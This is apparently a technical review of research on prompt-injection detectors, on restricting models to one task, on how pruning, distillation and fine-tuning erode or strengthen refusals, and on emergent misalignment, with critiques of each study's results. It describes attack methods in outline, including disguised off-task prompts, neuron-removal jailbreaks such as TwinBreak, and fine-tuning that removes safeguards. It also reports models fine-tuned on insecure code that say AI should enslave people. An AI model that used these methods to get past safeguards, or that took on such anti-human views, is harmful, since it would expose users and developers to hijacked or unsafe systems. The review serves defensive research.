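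General models aren't always as vulnerable as this baseline suggests. *INFUSE* (2026) tested indirect prompt injection against general models working as agents and found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average, as judged by a language model. The rate was 16.8% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 12.6% for the much newer GPT-5.4. A simpler automatic check reversed their order, giving 7.5% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 19.6% for GPT-5.4. GPT-3.5-Turbo completed only 17.5% of the agent tasks without an attack, so some attacks may have failed only because it couldn't carry them out. These figures aren't comparable with those from the Jatmo tests, which used simpler tasks and different injections.

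Other defences try to keep a general model's flexibility. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues propose structured queries, which separate the developer's prompt from the data without needing a new model for every task. Stronger white-box attacks have also defeated later fine-tuning defences.

### Detectors trained on familiar attacks

Instead of narrowing the main model, a developer can put a small, specialised model in front of it to detect injections. Researchers often score such detectors by F1, which combines precision $p$ (the share of flagged inputs that are attacks) with recall $r$ (the share of attacks that the detector flags):

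$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p + r}$$

In *PromptSleuth*, Wang, Zhang and Gu (2025) fine-tuned TinyLlama, a small language model, to detect prompt injections. It reached an F1 of 0.985 on attacks like those in its training data. They report that its performance fell significantly on new kinds of injection, but give no figure.

Another detector, Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, has only 86 million parameters and originally missed 59% of the attacks in the researchers' dataset. After fine-tuning, it missed none and raised no false alarms. The researchers then changed the content of the attacks but kept the structure of the tasks, and the fine-tuned detector missed 85 of 100. Fine-tuning had apparently taught it to recognise particular attacks rather than injections in general.

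Wang and colleagues also built PromptSleuth-Bench, a larger test set with attack styles missing from earlier ones. Some injections contain pleas for help or threats to report the model, while others hide the instruction inside structured data or split it into pieces. The table compares three detectors on this and two other test sets. DataSentinel is a fine-tuned model, while PromptArmor and PromptSleuth use general language models. Each cell gives the share of attacks missed, then the share of harmless inputs wrongly flagged.

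| Test set | DataSentinel | PromptArmor | PromptSleuth with GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel's own | 0% / 0% | 3.7% / 0.7% | 0% / 0% |
| PromptSleuth-Bench | 66.7% / 5.0% | 8.3% / 9.3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| AgentDojo | 48.8% / 0.0% | 11.7% / 3.6% | 3.4% / 2.4% |

The comparison isn't neutral, because Wang and colleagues designed both PromptSleuth and one of the test sets. The 66.7% is also doubtful, because when they split PromptSleuth-Bench into three parts by difficulty, DataSentinel missed 0%, 55% and 28% of the attacks, and no average of these can exceed 55%. But DataSentinel also missed almost half the attacks in AgentDojo, an existing set of tasks for agents that use tools, so it didn't repeat the perfect score it got on its own test set.

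PromptSleuth uses a general model to describe the developer's task and each task in the user's input in a few words. It flags an injection if any task in the input is unrelated to the developer's. This doesn't depend on the wording of the attack, but it needs a capable model. In a test with 43 attacks, GPT-4.1-mini caught all of them and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano missed 44%. The method is also less reliable when the attacker's task resembles the real one, such as booking the most expensive hotel instead of the cheapest.

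A broad detector therefore works better against new attack styles, but it can be slow. With GPT-5-mini, each check took 13.6 seconds on average, compared with 5.6 seconds for a trivial question to the same model. Piet and colleagues also point out that an attacker may be able to inject instructions into a language model that checks another model's work.

### Classifiers built from pruned models

Pruning a language model is a way to build a detector with less computation. In *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*, Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024) cut off a model's later layers and train a linear classifier on the activations of the last remaining layer. The later layers mostly help to choose the next word, which a detector doesn't have to do. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, training adjusts only the classifier's 897 parameters.

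A Qwen model pruned to 12 of its 24 layers reached an F1 of 0.98 on detecting prompt injections, compared with 0.97 for a classifier on all 24 layers. GPT-4o scored 0.92, and ProtectAI's DeBERTa, an existing injection detector, scored 0.73. The pruned model outperformed GPT-4o after training on 55 examples.

Sawtell and colleagues drew 5,000 pairs of system and user prompts from one collection, trained the classifier on about two thirds of them and tested it on the rest. Their claim that it generalises extremely well to unseen examples is therefore based on examples from the same collection as the training data. The other detectors in the comparison were not trained on this collection, which gave the pruned models an advantage. None of the tests used another collection of injections or a new style of attack, so the results don't show whether the pruned models would fail as the fine-tuned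 Prompt Guard did.

The Qwen model reached 0.96 even with a single layer. Wang and colleagues found that traditional classifiers could exceed 0.93 on known attacks. Much of the difference between attacks and harmless prompts in these datasets may therefore be in vocabulary, which an attacker can easily change.

The test for harmful content has a more serious problem, which is that all the unsafe examples came from one dataset and all the safe ones from another. A classifier could score well by telling the datasets apart, for instance by their writing style. The pruned models' F1 of 0.94 to 0.96 is therefore weak evidence that they recognise harmful content. A fair test would take safe and unsafe messages from the same source, then repeat the measurement on a source the classifier hadn't trained on.

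### Telling a model to decline other tasks

A model may fail to answer an off-task request because it lacks the ability, because its instructions forbid it, or because it was trained to decline. If it has the ability, an attacker only has to get past the refusal. Pruned and fine-tuned models often keep much of what they could do before, so a narrow assistant may be declining tasks it could still perform.

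Developers usually restrict a general model to one task with a system prompt, which is standing instructions placed before the conversation. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested this method on 20 openly available models. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, such as one that schedules medical appointments, and listed what each should answer and refuse. They used 3,351 factual exam questions as the off-task requests.

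They asked each question plainly, then had a language model rewrite it to look like part of the assistant's job. For example, a disguised question to the medical scheduler might present a physics problem as something a patient must solve before booking. The table gives some of the results in English.

| Model | Proper requests accepted | Plain off-task questions refused | Disguised ones refused |
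|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3, 70 billion parameters | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen-3, 235 billion | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Qwen-3, 14 billion | 95.9% | 98.6% | 16.4% |
| Qwen-3, 8 billion | 87.5% | 99.0% | 46.0% |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% |
| Mistral, 24 billion | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |

Qwen-3 refused almost all plain questions outside its task but fewer disguised ones, so a developer who tested only plain questions would overestimate how well it was restricted. Mistral resisted disguised questions best, but it also refused more than a quarter of the requests it should have accepted. Larger models weren't consistently better, since the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3 refused more disguised questions than the 235-billion-parameter version.

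Extra prompts that direct the model back to its assigned policy raised refusals by up to 41% for Llama-3.3. Prompts that focus the model on the underlying question raised refusals by up to 23%.

Answering an exam question does little harm in itself, but Lei and colleagues argue that a model shouldn't be trusted with more complicated rules if it can't recognise an obvious off-task question. That is plausible, though their test doesn't measure whether the same models break more important rules, such as those on private data.

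### Training a model to decline

Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, compared system prompts with several kinds of training. All of the trained models also had the system prompt:

- Fine-tuning teaches the model to answer wanted requests and to respond to others with a fixed refusal.
- Preference training gives the model a better and a worse response to each request and teaches it to favour the better one.
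- Circuit breakers change the model's internal activations on unwanted requests so much that it can't produce a normal answer.
- A probe leaves the model alone. A small separate network reads the model's activations and decides whether to reject the request.

Circuit breakers use two loss terms. If $r(x)$ is the original model's activation vector for a request $x$ and $r'(x)$ is the trained model's, the terms are

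$$L_{\text{wanted}} = \|r(x) - r'(x)\|_2^2, \qquad L_{\text{unwanted}} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(r(x), r'(x))\big)$$

The first loss term trains the model to keep its activations on wanted requests unchanged. The second is zero once the angle between the new and old activations on an unwanted request is at least 90 degrees. The model may then answer unwanted requests with garbled text instead of a polite refusal.

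The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model in two experiments. In the first, the model was trained to accept classification and writing requests and reject mathematics and programming requests. The second reversed this. Both tested the model on question answering and general requests such as recipes, neither of which appeared in training. Each cell gives the share of requests rejected in the first experiment, then the second.

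| Method | Wanted requests | Unwanted kinds used in training | Unwanted kinds absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt alone | 10% / 16% | 70% / 33% | 42% / 28% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% / 0% | 95% / 99% | 28% / 52% |
| Preference training | 1% / 1% | 100% / 100% | 54% / 78% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% / 16% | 100% / 100% | 79% / 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% / 26% | 100% / 100% | 54% / 64% |
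| Probe | 19% / 4% | 100% / 100% | 91% / 93% |

Fine-tuning worked almost perfectly on the kinds of request seen in training. On unfamiliar kinds in the first experiment, the fine-tuned model rejected fewer requests than the model with the same system prompt but no fine-tuning. It had apparently learned to refuse mathematics and programming rather than everything outside its task. The fine-tuned injection detectors failed in much the same way.

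More varied training examples help a model reject unfamiliar requests. In the second experiment, the model trained on six kinds of task to reject instead of two, and it rejected 52% of unfamiliar requests. The tasks it was meant to perform also differed, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that variety was the cause, but Yunis and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the number of rejected tasks directly. They recommend fine-tuning or a probe when varied examples are available, and circuit breakers otherwise. Circuit breakers are harder to tune, and small changes in the number of training steps can change the results a lot.

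Circuit breakers also held up better than the other methods against adversarial prompts. Yunis and colleagues think this is because fine-tuning and preference training mainly change activations near the end of the prompt, while circuit breakers change them throughout. That would leave an attacker fewer places where the original behaviour is intact. But circuit breakers act on a model that once had the ability, and the tests don't show what an attacker with the weights could restore by further training, because they used only prompts.

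### Limiting what the model can output

A developer can prevent a model from performing other tasks by limiting its outputs, even if its weights still hold the necessary knowledge. For example, the pruned classifiers of Sawtell and colleagues output only a score, so no prompt can make them write malware or reveal a password, although an attacker may still cause them to misclassify an input.

The same protection is available for three of the Jatmo tasks: sentiment, toxicity and sentence similarity. If the surrounding program accepts only the permitted labels or ratings, an injected instruction can at most change the answer. Suri and McCrae recommend adding similar limits on output format to Jatmo.

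Piet and colleagues warn that an output in the right format can still be false. A fixed list of outputs also won't work for summaries and translations, which need free text. For these tasks, the developer can at least restrict the model's privileges, so that a hijacked summariser can mislead its reader but can't send emails.

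## What happens to refusals when a language model is pruned, distilled or fine-tuned?

Fine-tuning and distillation often make a language model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the training data are harmless. The effect of pruning is harder to predict. Light pruning has sometimes increased refusals, while heavier pruning has sometimes reduced them. Some researchers now prune models to make them safer, but those models may also refuse harmless requests more often.

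### Why refusals are easy to lose

Developers usually teach a language model to refuse near the end of its training, after it has learned from an enormous amount of text, some of it harmful. The refusals come from a much smaller set of examples or human judgements. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can Native Safety Travel?* that this stage often changes the weights only modestly, so later training on something unrelated can overwrite the refusals.

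The opening words of a reply strongly affect whether a model refuses, because a model that has started to answer tends to continue. Suppose a harmful request gives a logit of 3 to starting a refusal and 1 to starting an answer. If we ignore all other openings, the model refuses 88% of the time. Fine-tuning on mathematics problems, where every reply starts with an answer, might raise the second logit by 2.5 on all requests. The model would then refuse the harmful request only 38% of the time.

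The usual narrowing procedures do nothing to prevent this, because the data for calibration, distillation or fine-tuning rarely contain harmful requests.

### Light pruning can increase refusals

Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, found that moderate pruning made some models harder to jailbreak. They tested three 7-billion-parameter chat models: LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2. They put each of 225 harmful tasks into ten jailbreak templates, which gave 2,250 prompts. They used the pruning method Wanda to remove 10%, 20% or 30% of the weights in the attention layers, without retraining.

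LLaMA-2 Chat resisted jailbreaks best when pruned to 20% sparsity, where its refusal rate rose by an average of 8.5% across five categories of task. Its resistance was lower at 30%. Vicuna improved moderately and Mistral hardly at all. LLaMA-2 Chat was the only one of the three trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, and it was also the most resistant before pruning. Pruning therefore seems to have strengthened refusals that the model had already learned.

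Loss of ability probably doesn't explain the gain in safety. Hasan and colleagues counted a reply as a successful jailbreak even if the model attempted the task and failed, so failed attempts did not make a model look safer. At 20% sparsity, LLaMA-2 Chat's MMLU score fell only from 48.3 to 47.5.

Hasan and colleagues think that pruning acts as regularisation, meaning that it removes details the model has fitted too closely and so helps it cope with unfamiliar prompts. They give three pieces of evidence:

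- The words of the harmful task directed more of their attention at each other and less at the jailbreak story around them. This effect also peaked at 20% sparsity.
- The pruned model found jailbreak templates more surprising, as measured by perplexity, than the original did.
- In linear regression with correlated inputs, removing 30% of the coefficients by Wanda's score lowered the error on new data in 11 of 12 settings.

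The regression gains were only 2% at most, and linear regression doesn't involve refusals. The attention result is more relevant, but attention and refusals could peak at the same sparsity without one causing the other.

Two further tests by Hasan and colleagues add little evidence. They ran the GCG attack on only ten prompts. It succeeded on four against the original model, five at 10% sparsity, four at 20%, none at 30% and four at 40%. They report the result at 30% as significant, with a p-value of 0.03, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives about 0.09. They also put prompts from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, into their templates. The original LLaMA-2 Chat already refused 5,699 of these 5,720 prompts, and the best pruned version refused 5,706.

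### Pruning to remove harmful behaviour

Wanda keeps the weights that matter for general text. A developer who wants a safer model can instead look for weights that matter mainly when the model gives harmful answers. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, do this by collecting safe and unsafe replies from the model itself. They adapt Wanda's score so that it measures activations only while the model writes its reply, and compare the two kinds of reply:

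$$I_{ij} = \frac{|W_{ij}|\, a_j^{\text{unsafe}}}{|W_{ij}|\, a_j^{\text{safe}} + \epsilon}$$

Here $a_j$ is the size of input $j$ during unsafe or safe replies, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The weight nearly cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the score depends mostly on which inputs are more active during unsafe replies.

The method removes 10% of the weights in one component of the network, recomputes the scores and repeats until it has removed about 3% of all weights. A search keeps several candidate networks at each step and favours those that still give safe replies but are less likely to give unsafe ones. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B, with usefulness scored out of 10 on a set of conversations.

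| Method | Unsafe replies | Harmless requests refused | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.8% | 22.7% | 8.07 |
| Preference training | 17.0% | 23.7% | 7.95 |
| Circuit breakers | 0% | 100% | 8.16 |
| Prompt that puts safety first | 0% | 59.7% | 7.33 |
| Pruning in one step | 11.2% | 36.3% | 2.70 |
| Pruning step by step, with search | 1.17% | 46.0% | 7.13 |

The pruned model refused twice as many harmless requests as the original and was about 12% less useful by Si and colleagues' score, though they describe the loss of general performance as negligible. The trade-off was better in a 23-billion-parameter Mistral model, where unsafe replies fell from 15.8% to 3.8% and refusals of harmless requests rose from 16.3% to 24.3%.

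The pruned 7-billion-parameter model was also harder to jailbreak. GCG's success rate fell from 53.2% to 17.5%, and the rate for PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the prompt, fell from 54.0% to 21.8%. Pruning made the first word of a harmful answer less likely and the usual refusal phrases more likely, but it barely changed the model's predictions on the harmful requests. The model probably still recognises what the user is asking for, so an attacker with the weights could try to bring back the harmful answers with a little training.

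Li, Wang and Duan (2026), in *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining*, prune for a different purpose, which is to make a model respond more strongly to an instruction to be safe. They work with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They run the model with and without a safety prompt on 128 images of things such as guns and alcohol, and score each weight by

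$$\text{score}_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \sqrt{\max\big(0,\ \|A_j^{\text{prompt}}\|_2^2 - \|A_j^{\text{none}}\|_2^2\big)}$$

where $A_j$ is the activation that feeds the weight. If the safety prompt raises the norm of one activation from 3 to 5, a weight of 0.5 on it scores $0.5 \times \sqrt{25 - 9} = 2$. A weight on an activation that gets weaker scores zero, however useful it is for ordinary questions.

The table gives the average share of harmful requests that got a safe reply on three tests. Every model had the safety prompt.

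| Model | Unpruned | Wanda, 20% sparsity | Safety-based pruning, 20% | Wanda, 50% | Safety-based pruning, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Mistral-7B | 78.0% | 79.9% | 83.9% | 70.4% | 83.5% |
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | 86.6% | 80.5% | 87.6% | 94.4% | 96.5% |

With ordinary Wanda pruning, LLaVA's safety score rose slightly at low sparsity and fell at high sparsity, as LLaMA-2 Chat's did, while InstructBLIP showed the opposite pattern. The score counts any reply without harmful content as safe, so a model too damaged to answer would also score well. This may partly explain InstructBLIP's high scores at 50% sparsity, although Li and colleagues report that their own method preserves performance on ordinary tasks.

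"Pruning for Protection" tested the Wanda pruning method, and its main result was that moderate pruning increased refusals. It has nevertheless been cited as evidence that magnitude pruning can significantly reduce safety.

### Spreading refusals across the network

Refusal can depend on a small share of a model's weights (Wei, Huang and colleagues, *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, 2024). If pruning happens to remove those weights, or an attacker deletes them, the model may stop refusing requests but keep its other abilities.

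Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mask2Shield*, try to make refusal depend on more of the network by training the model with its most important refusal neurons switched off:

1. For each layer, they fit a simple classifier that uses the neurons' activations to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. They select the neurons that contribute unusually strongly to recognising harmful prompts.
2. They set those neurons to zero while the model processes a harmful request, and train it to refuse anyway.
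3. They leave all neurons on for a harmless request, and train the model to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of the original.

The total loss is

$$L = 5\,L_{\text{refusal}}^{\text{masked}} + 0.5\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{original}}\,\|\,p_{\text{trained}}\big)$$

The selected neurons can't contribute to lowering the first term, so training has to produce refusals using the rest of the network. The second term discourages the model from refusing everything. Training uses only 600 pairs of harmful and harmless requests.

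The test is stricter than the training because the attacker searches the trained model for refusal neurons again, using a different selection method. Across ten models, this attack succeeded on 80 to 279 of 313 harmful prompts before training and on 1 to 44 afterwards. In Llama-3-8B, successes fell from 261 to 1. Another attack, TwinBreak, removes neurons over several rounds and succeeds on about 96% of one set of harmful requests against ordinary models. Against models trained this way, its success rate was 12% for a LLaMA-2 model and 0% for a Qwen2.5 model.

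Removing more neurons doesn't necessarily get around the defence. In one trained model with a billion parameters, attack success stayed below 6% at every sparsity tested, and by 10% sparsity the model no longer produced valid text. But the training reduced some other abilities. For example, Gemma-7B's mathematics score fell from 33% to 26%.

*Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) uses a similar method that switches off the refusal neurons gradually. The paper reports that this also helped against ordinary jailbreak prompts, which the training did not include. Neither paper covers an attacker who retrains the model, so spreading refusals across more neurons may not protect them from fine-tuning.

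### Copying refusals from a safer teacher

If the problem is that distillation data contain no harmful requests, a developer could add some. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this with about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. The teacher was OpenAI's o1-mini, which gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of the prompts in a separate multilingual test. The students were finished chat models trained on the teacher's written answers, because OpenAI doesn't reveal the teacher's output probabilities.

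The students gave unsafe answers more often after distillation. Gemma-2-2B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 5.0% to an average of 19.7% over several training runs, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 5.7% to 8.6%. Llama-3-8B's rose from 12.5% to 13.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among larger students, the rate rose by 6.8 percentage points for Gemma-3-12B and 0.9 for Qwen3-14B.

The researchers had used LoRA, which freezes the original weights $W_0$ and trains two small matrices whose product $BA$ is added to them. Training all of Gemma-2-2B's weights gave a similar result (19.8%), so LoRA wasn't the cause.

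The type of answer mattered. The teacher often replied to a harmful prompt with a careful discussion instead of a simple refusal. Zhang and colleagues call these discussions boundary answers. An automatic judge classified 33% of the teacher's answers as boundary answers and 57% as simple refusals. The table shows the results of training the students only on simple refusals. The middle columns come from single training runs.

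| Student | Unsafe answers before | Trained on all answers | Trained on simple refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

A large model can discuss a dangerous subject without giving harmful details, but a small student model that copies its style may learn to engage with the request without learning which details to leave out. Simple refusals are easier to copy, but they can teach the student to refuse too much. Both excessive refusal and better judgement can lower the rate of unsafe answers, so a falling rate isn't enough to tell them apart.

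Gemma still got worse with simple refusals, so there must be other causes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on a narrow task made the students forget earlier safety training. That explanation fits the fact that all three students also lost 5 to 8 points on mathematics problems after training on all the answers. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that distillation amplified the teacher's weaknesses, but the evidence for that is thin.

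Part of the increase in unsafe answers may come from better language skills. Before distillation, 87% of Qwen's answers in Swahili were invalid, for instance because they made no sense. Afterwards, about 10% fewer were invalid, and the rate of unsafe answers rose by a similar amount.

### Distilling on harmless instructions

Most developers distil for usefulness and don't include harmful prompts in the training data. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three chat models, each from a larger teacher in the same family, on 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers. The training gave equal weight to the teacher's probabilities and the correct answers.

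Chat models normally receive text with special markers that separate the user's words from the model's. The researchers also trained some students with these markers and others on plain text, but tested them all in the chat format. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the students answered on two tests, SORRY-Bench and then HarmBench. The last column shows results for ordinary fine-tuning on the same instructions, without a teacher.

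| Student | Before training | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat format | Fine-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% / 12.2% | 27.4% / 29.8% | 30.9% / 39.8% | 28.7% / 22.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.0% / 11.6% | 19.2% / 14.3% | 51.4% / 19.6% | 53.2% / 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.3% / 17.7% | 34.9% / 17.8% | 41.0% / 30.8% | 41.7% / 31.9% |

Distillation on harmless data in the chat format made every student more willing to answer harmful requests. Using a teacher with intact refusals did little to prevent this, since the distilled students were no safer overall than the fine-tuned ones. Distillation on plain text weakened refusals less, probably because it changed the students' behaviour less in the format that people use. It also improved usefulness less, raising Llama's score for following instructions from 19.8 to 24.8, compared with 29.0 for the chat format.

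Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format is the main cause of the loss of refusals. To test this, they gave either the teacher or the student the chat format and the other plain text. When only the student had the chat format, Llama answered 13.4% of the HarmBench requests, barely more than before training. It answered 39.8% when both had the chat format and 29.8% when both had plain text. For Llama, matching formats therefore seem to matter more than the student's format alone. Gemma's answer rate rose sharply only when both had the chat format.

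### Unsafe behaviour hidden in harmless answers

The teachers in that experiment were reasonably safe. If a teacher has lost its refusals, a student can pick up some of the same behaviour from the teacher's answers even when they contain nothing harmful. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this kind of effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much gets through. They weakened the refusals of two teachers by shifting their internal activations, and used five different strengths. Each teacher then answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and a fresh copy of the same original model trained on the answers. A control student trained on answers from the unaltered teacher. The researchers define the transfer ratio as

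$$\tau = \frac{\text{student's rate} - \text{control student's rate}}{\text{altered teacher's rate} - \text{unaltered teacher's rate}}$$

where each rate is the share of 100 harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer.

| Change to the teacher | Llama-2-7B: teacher | Student | Qwen2.5-7B: teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Moderate | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| Strong | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
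| Strongest | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

For the strongest change to Qwen2.5, the ratio is $(60 - 6)/(92 - 4) = 0.61$, so the student inherited about three fifths of the teacher's loss of safety. Llama-2 students stayed almost as safe as the control until the teacher had lost nearly all its refusals.

A developer who checked the training data for harmful content would have found none. But the altered answers may have differed in detectable ways, such as containing fewer warnings. At the strongest setting, 19% of the Llama-2 teacher's outputs in the safety test were garbled, so part of that student's loss may come from training on poor text. König and colleagues say future tests should shift the activations in random directions to rule out a general effect of disturbing the teacher.

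The students also shared their teacher's starting weights. Earlier work suggests that the effect may fail between very different models, so these results apply mainly to developers who distil within one model family. This is common, and Budathoki and colleagues did it in their experiments.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) is the classic demonstration that fine-tuning weakens refusals. They removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples. Fine-tuning on popular sets of harmless instructions also weakened refusals, though less.

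Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals in newer models. Shang and colleagues gave three models the same safety training, then fine-tuned each for one pass through the mathematics problems in GSM8K. The average success rate of harmful requests across four tests rose from 2.6% to 14.2% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 0.6% to 18.7% for one with 3 billion and from 0.5% to 16.7% for one with 8 billion. All three models would have looked safe before fine-tuning, so developers have to repeat the safety tests afterwards, even if the data are only arithmetic.

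Vision-language models can also lose refusals when they are fine-tuned. One with 3 billion parameters answered none of the harmful requests after safety training, but answered 33% of them after fine-tuning on science questions.

### Refusals learned from the start

If refusals are fragile because developers add them late, teaching them earlier should help. SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, was trained on web text that its developers had rewritten for safety. They rephrased moderately unsafe pages and turned the worst into educational articles and conversations containing refusals. After the same late safety training and mathematics fine-tuning, harmful requests succeeded only 0.8% of the time.

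SafeLM is also much less capable. It scores 26.6% on MMLU, barely better than guessing, so some of its apparent safety may come from its inability to give a useful harmful answer. Shang and colleagues therefore tried to transfer its refusals to more capable models by distillation.

In their method, the student writes its own reply to a safety-related text, and the teacher gives its probabilities for each next word along the way. The loss is

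$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim p_S} \Big[ \sum_l \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{S}(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<l})\,\|\,p_{T}(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<l})\big) \Big]$$

where $\hat{y}_{<l}$ is what the student has written before position $l$. The teacher can thus correct a student that has already started a harmful answer, a situation that would rarely come up in the teacher's own replies. The student also trains on ordinary conversations, so that it stays useful. The table compares models with 1.7 billion parameters.

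| Model | Harmful requests answered | After mathematics fine-tuning | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late safety training only | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| SafeLM | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| Student of SafeLM, trained on its own replies | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |
| Student of SafeLM, trained on the teacher's replies | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| Student of a teacher with late safety training only | 1.8% | 15.8% | 48.1% |

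After fine-tuning, only the student that had learned from SafeLM using the student's own replies kept most of its safety. Its accuracy suggests that this was probably not because it was incompetent. The two other students had looked nearly as safe before fine-tuning. The benefit was smaller for a student from a different model family. For Llama-3-8B, harmful requests succeeded 11.9% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 16.7% without distillation.

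The protection also disappears if the fine-tuning data contain enough harmful material. Shang and colleagues replaced part of the mathematics data with harmful questions and answers and tested the models on similar questions. With 10% harmful data, the distilled student gave unsafe answers 51.0% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the model with late safety training only. At 20% and above, the two were about equally unsafe. With 20% harmful data, SafeLM itself gave unsafe answers only 23.2% of the time, so distillation had transferred only part of its resistance.

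### Narrow training that changes general behaviour

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user about them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious or anti-human answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave people.

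The broad misbehaviour caused by fine-tuning on insecure code is a different failure from losing refusals. A comparison model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests accepted many more of them, but rarely misbehaved when asked ordinary questions. The apparent intention behind the training examples also mattered. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, training on the same code did not produce the broad misbehaviour.

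In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on bad medical, financial and sports advice, including models with as few as 500 million parameters. A developer who fine-tunes a small specialist model on poor advice could therefore cause problems well outside the model's subject.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI linked the effect to internal features that represent a kind of malicious character. They also found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behaviour. However, the same sort of training often weakens refusals in a model that was safe to begin with.

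## Which attacks carry over from the original model, and which does compression create?

Adversarial examples and backdoors often carry over from an original model to its pruned or fine-tuned copies, because the copies keep most of its weights. An attacker can therefore use a public original to prepare an attack without seeing the copy. Deleting weights that the new task doesn't need can make these attacks less likely to carry over. Compression also creates new attacks. Someone can plant behaviour that appears only after a user prunes or distils the model, and pruning can make it easier to tell whose data a network was trained on.

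### Why attacks on the original work on its copies

A transfer attack uses adversarial examples made on one model to fool another. A linear classifier shows why pruned copies are easy targets. Suppose its weights are 3, −2, 0.5 and −0.2, and the attacker can change each input by up to 0.1. The best attack lowers every input with a positive weight and raises every input with a negative one, which reduces the score by 0.57.

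Magnitude pruning now removes the last two weights. The same attack reduces the pruned classifier's score by 0.5, and a direct attack could not reduce it further, because pruning never changes the sign of a weight. The score of a separately trained classifier with weights 2, 1, 2 and −1 would fall by only 0.4 under the same attack, compared with 0.6 under a direct one. The match is less exact in a deep network, because pruning changes which units respond to an image and retraining changes the remaining weights.

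Vora and colleagues tested pruned copies of four CIFAR-10 classifiers on adversarial images made against the unpruned originals. The PGD perturbations were too large to show whether pruned copies inherit vulnerabilities, because those made on ResNet50 also cut the accuracy of three other architectures to between 8.6% and 12.5%. The Carlini–Wagner attack made much smaller changes, so its results show more clearly whether a shared origin matters. The table gives each network's drop from its clean accuracy under this attack, in percentage points.

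| Network | Original, attacked directly | Copy without half its filters, same images | Original, images made on ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 9.8 | 10.0 | – |
| VGG19 | 12.4 | 12.0 | 1.1 |
| DenseNet121 | 11.2 | 14.4 | 0.3 |
| MobileNet | 11.7 | 14.8 | 0.7 |

The pruned copies lost about as much accuracy as the originals or more, while images made on an unrelated architecture did almost no damage. Oddly, two of the copies did worse than the networks the attack was designed for. This can't be attributed to pruning alone, because the copies had also trained for longer. The attack was also weak. It ran for only ten steps, and the originals still classified at least 67% of the images correctly. A stronger attack would do more damage to the originals, but it might also exploit details that the copies don't share.

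### One perturbation for every image

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a network on many different images, so an attacker can prepare it once and reuse it instead of computing a new perturbation for each image. *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models* (Matachana, Co et al., 2020) tested how well such patterns transfer between a ResNet18 and compressed versions of it, using patterns that could change each colour value by up to 10/255.

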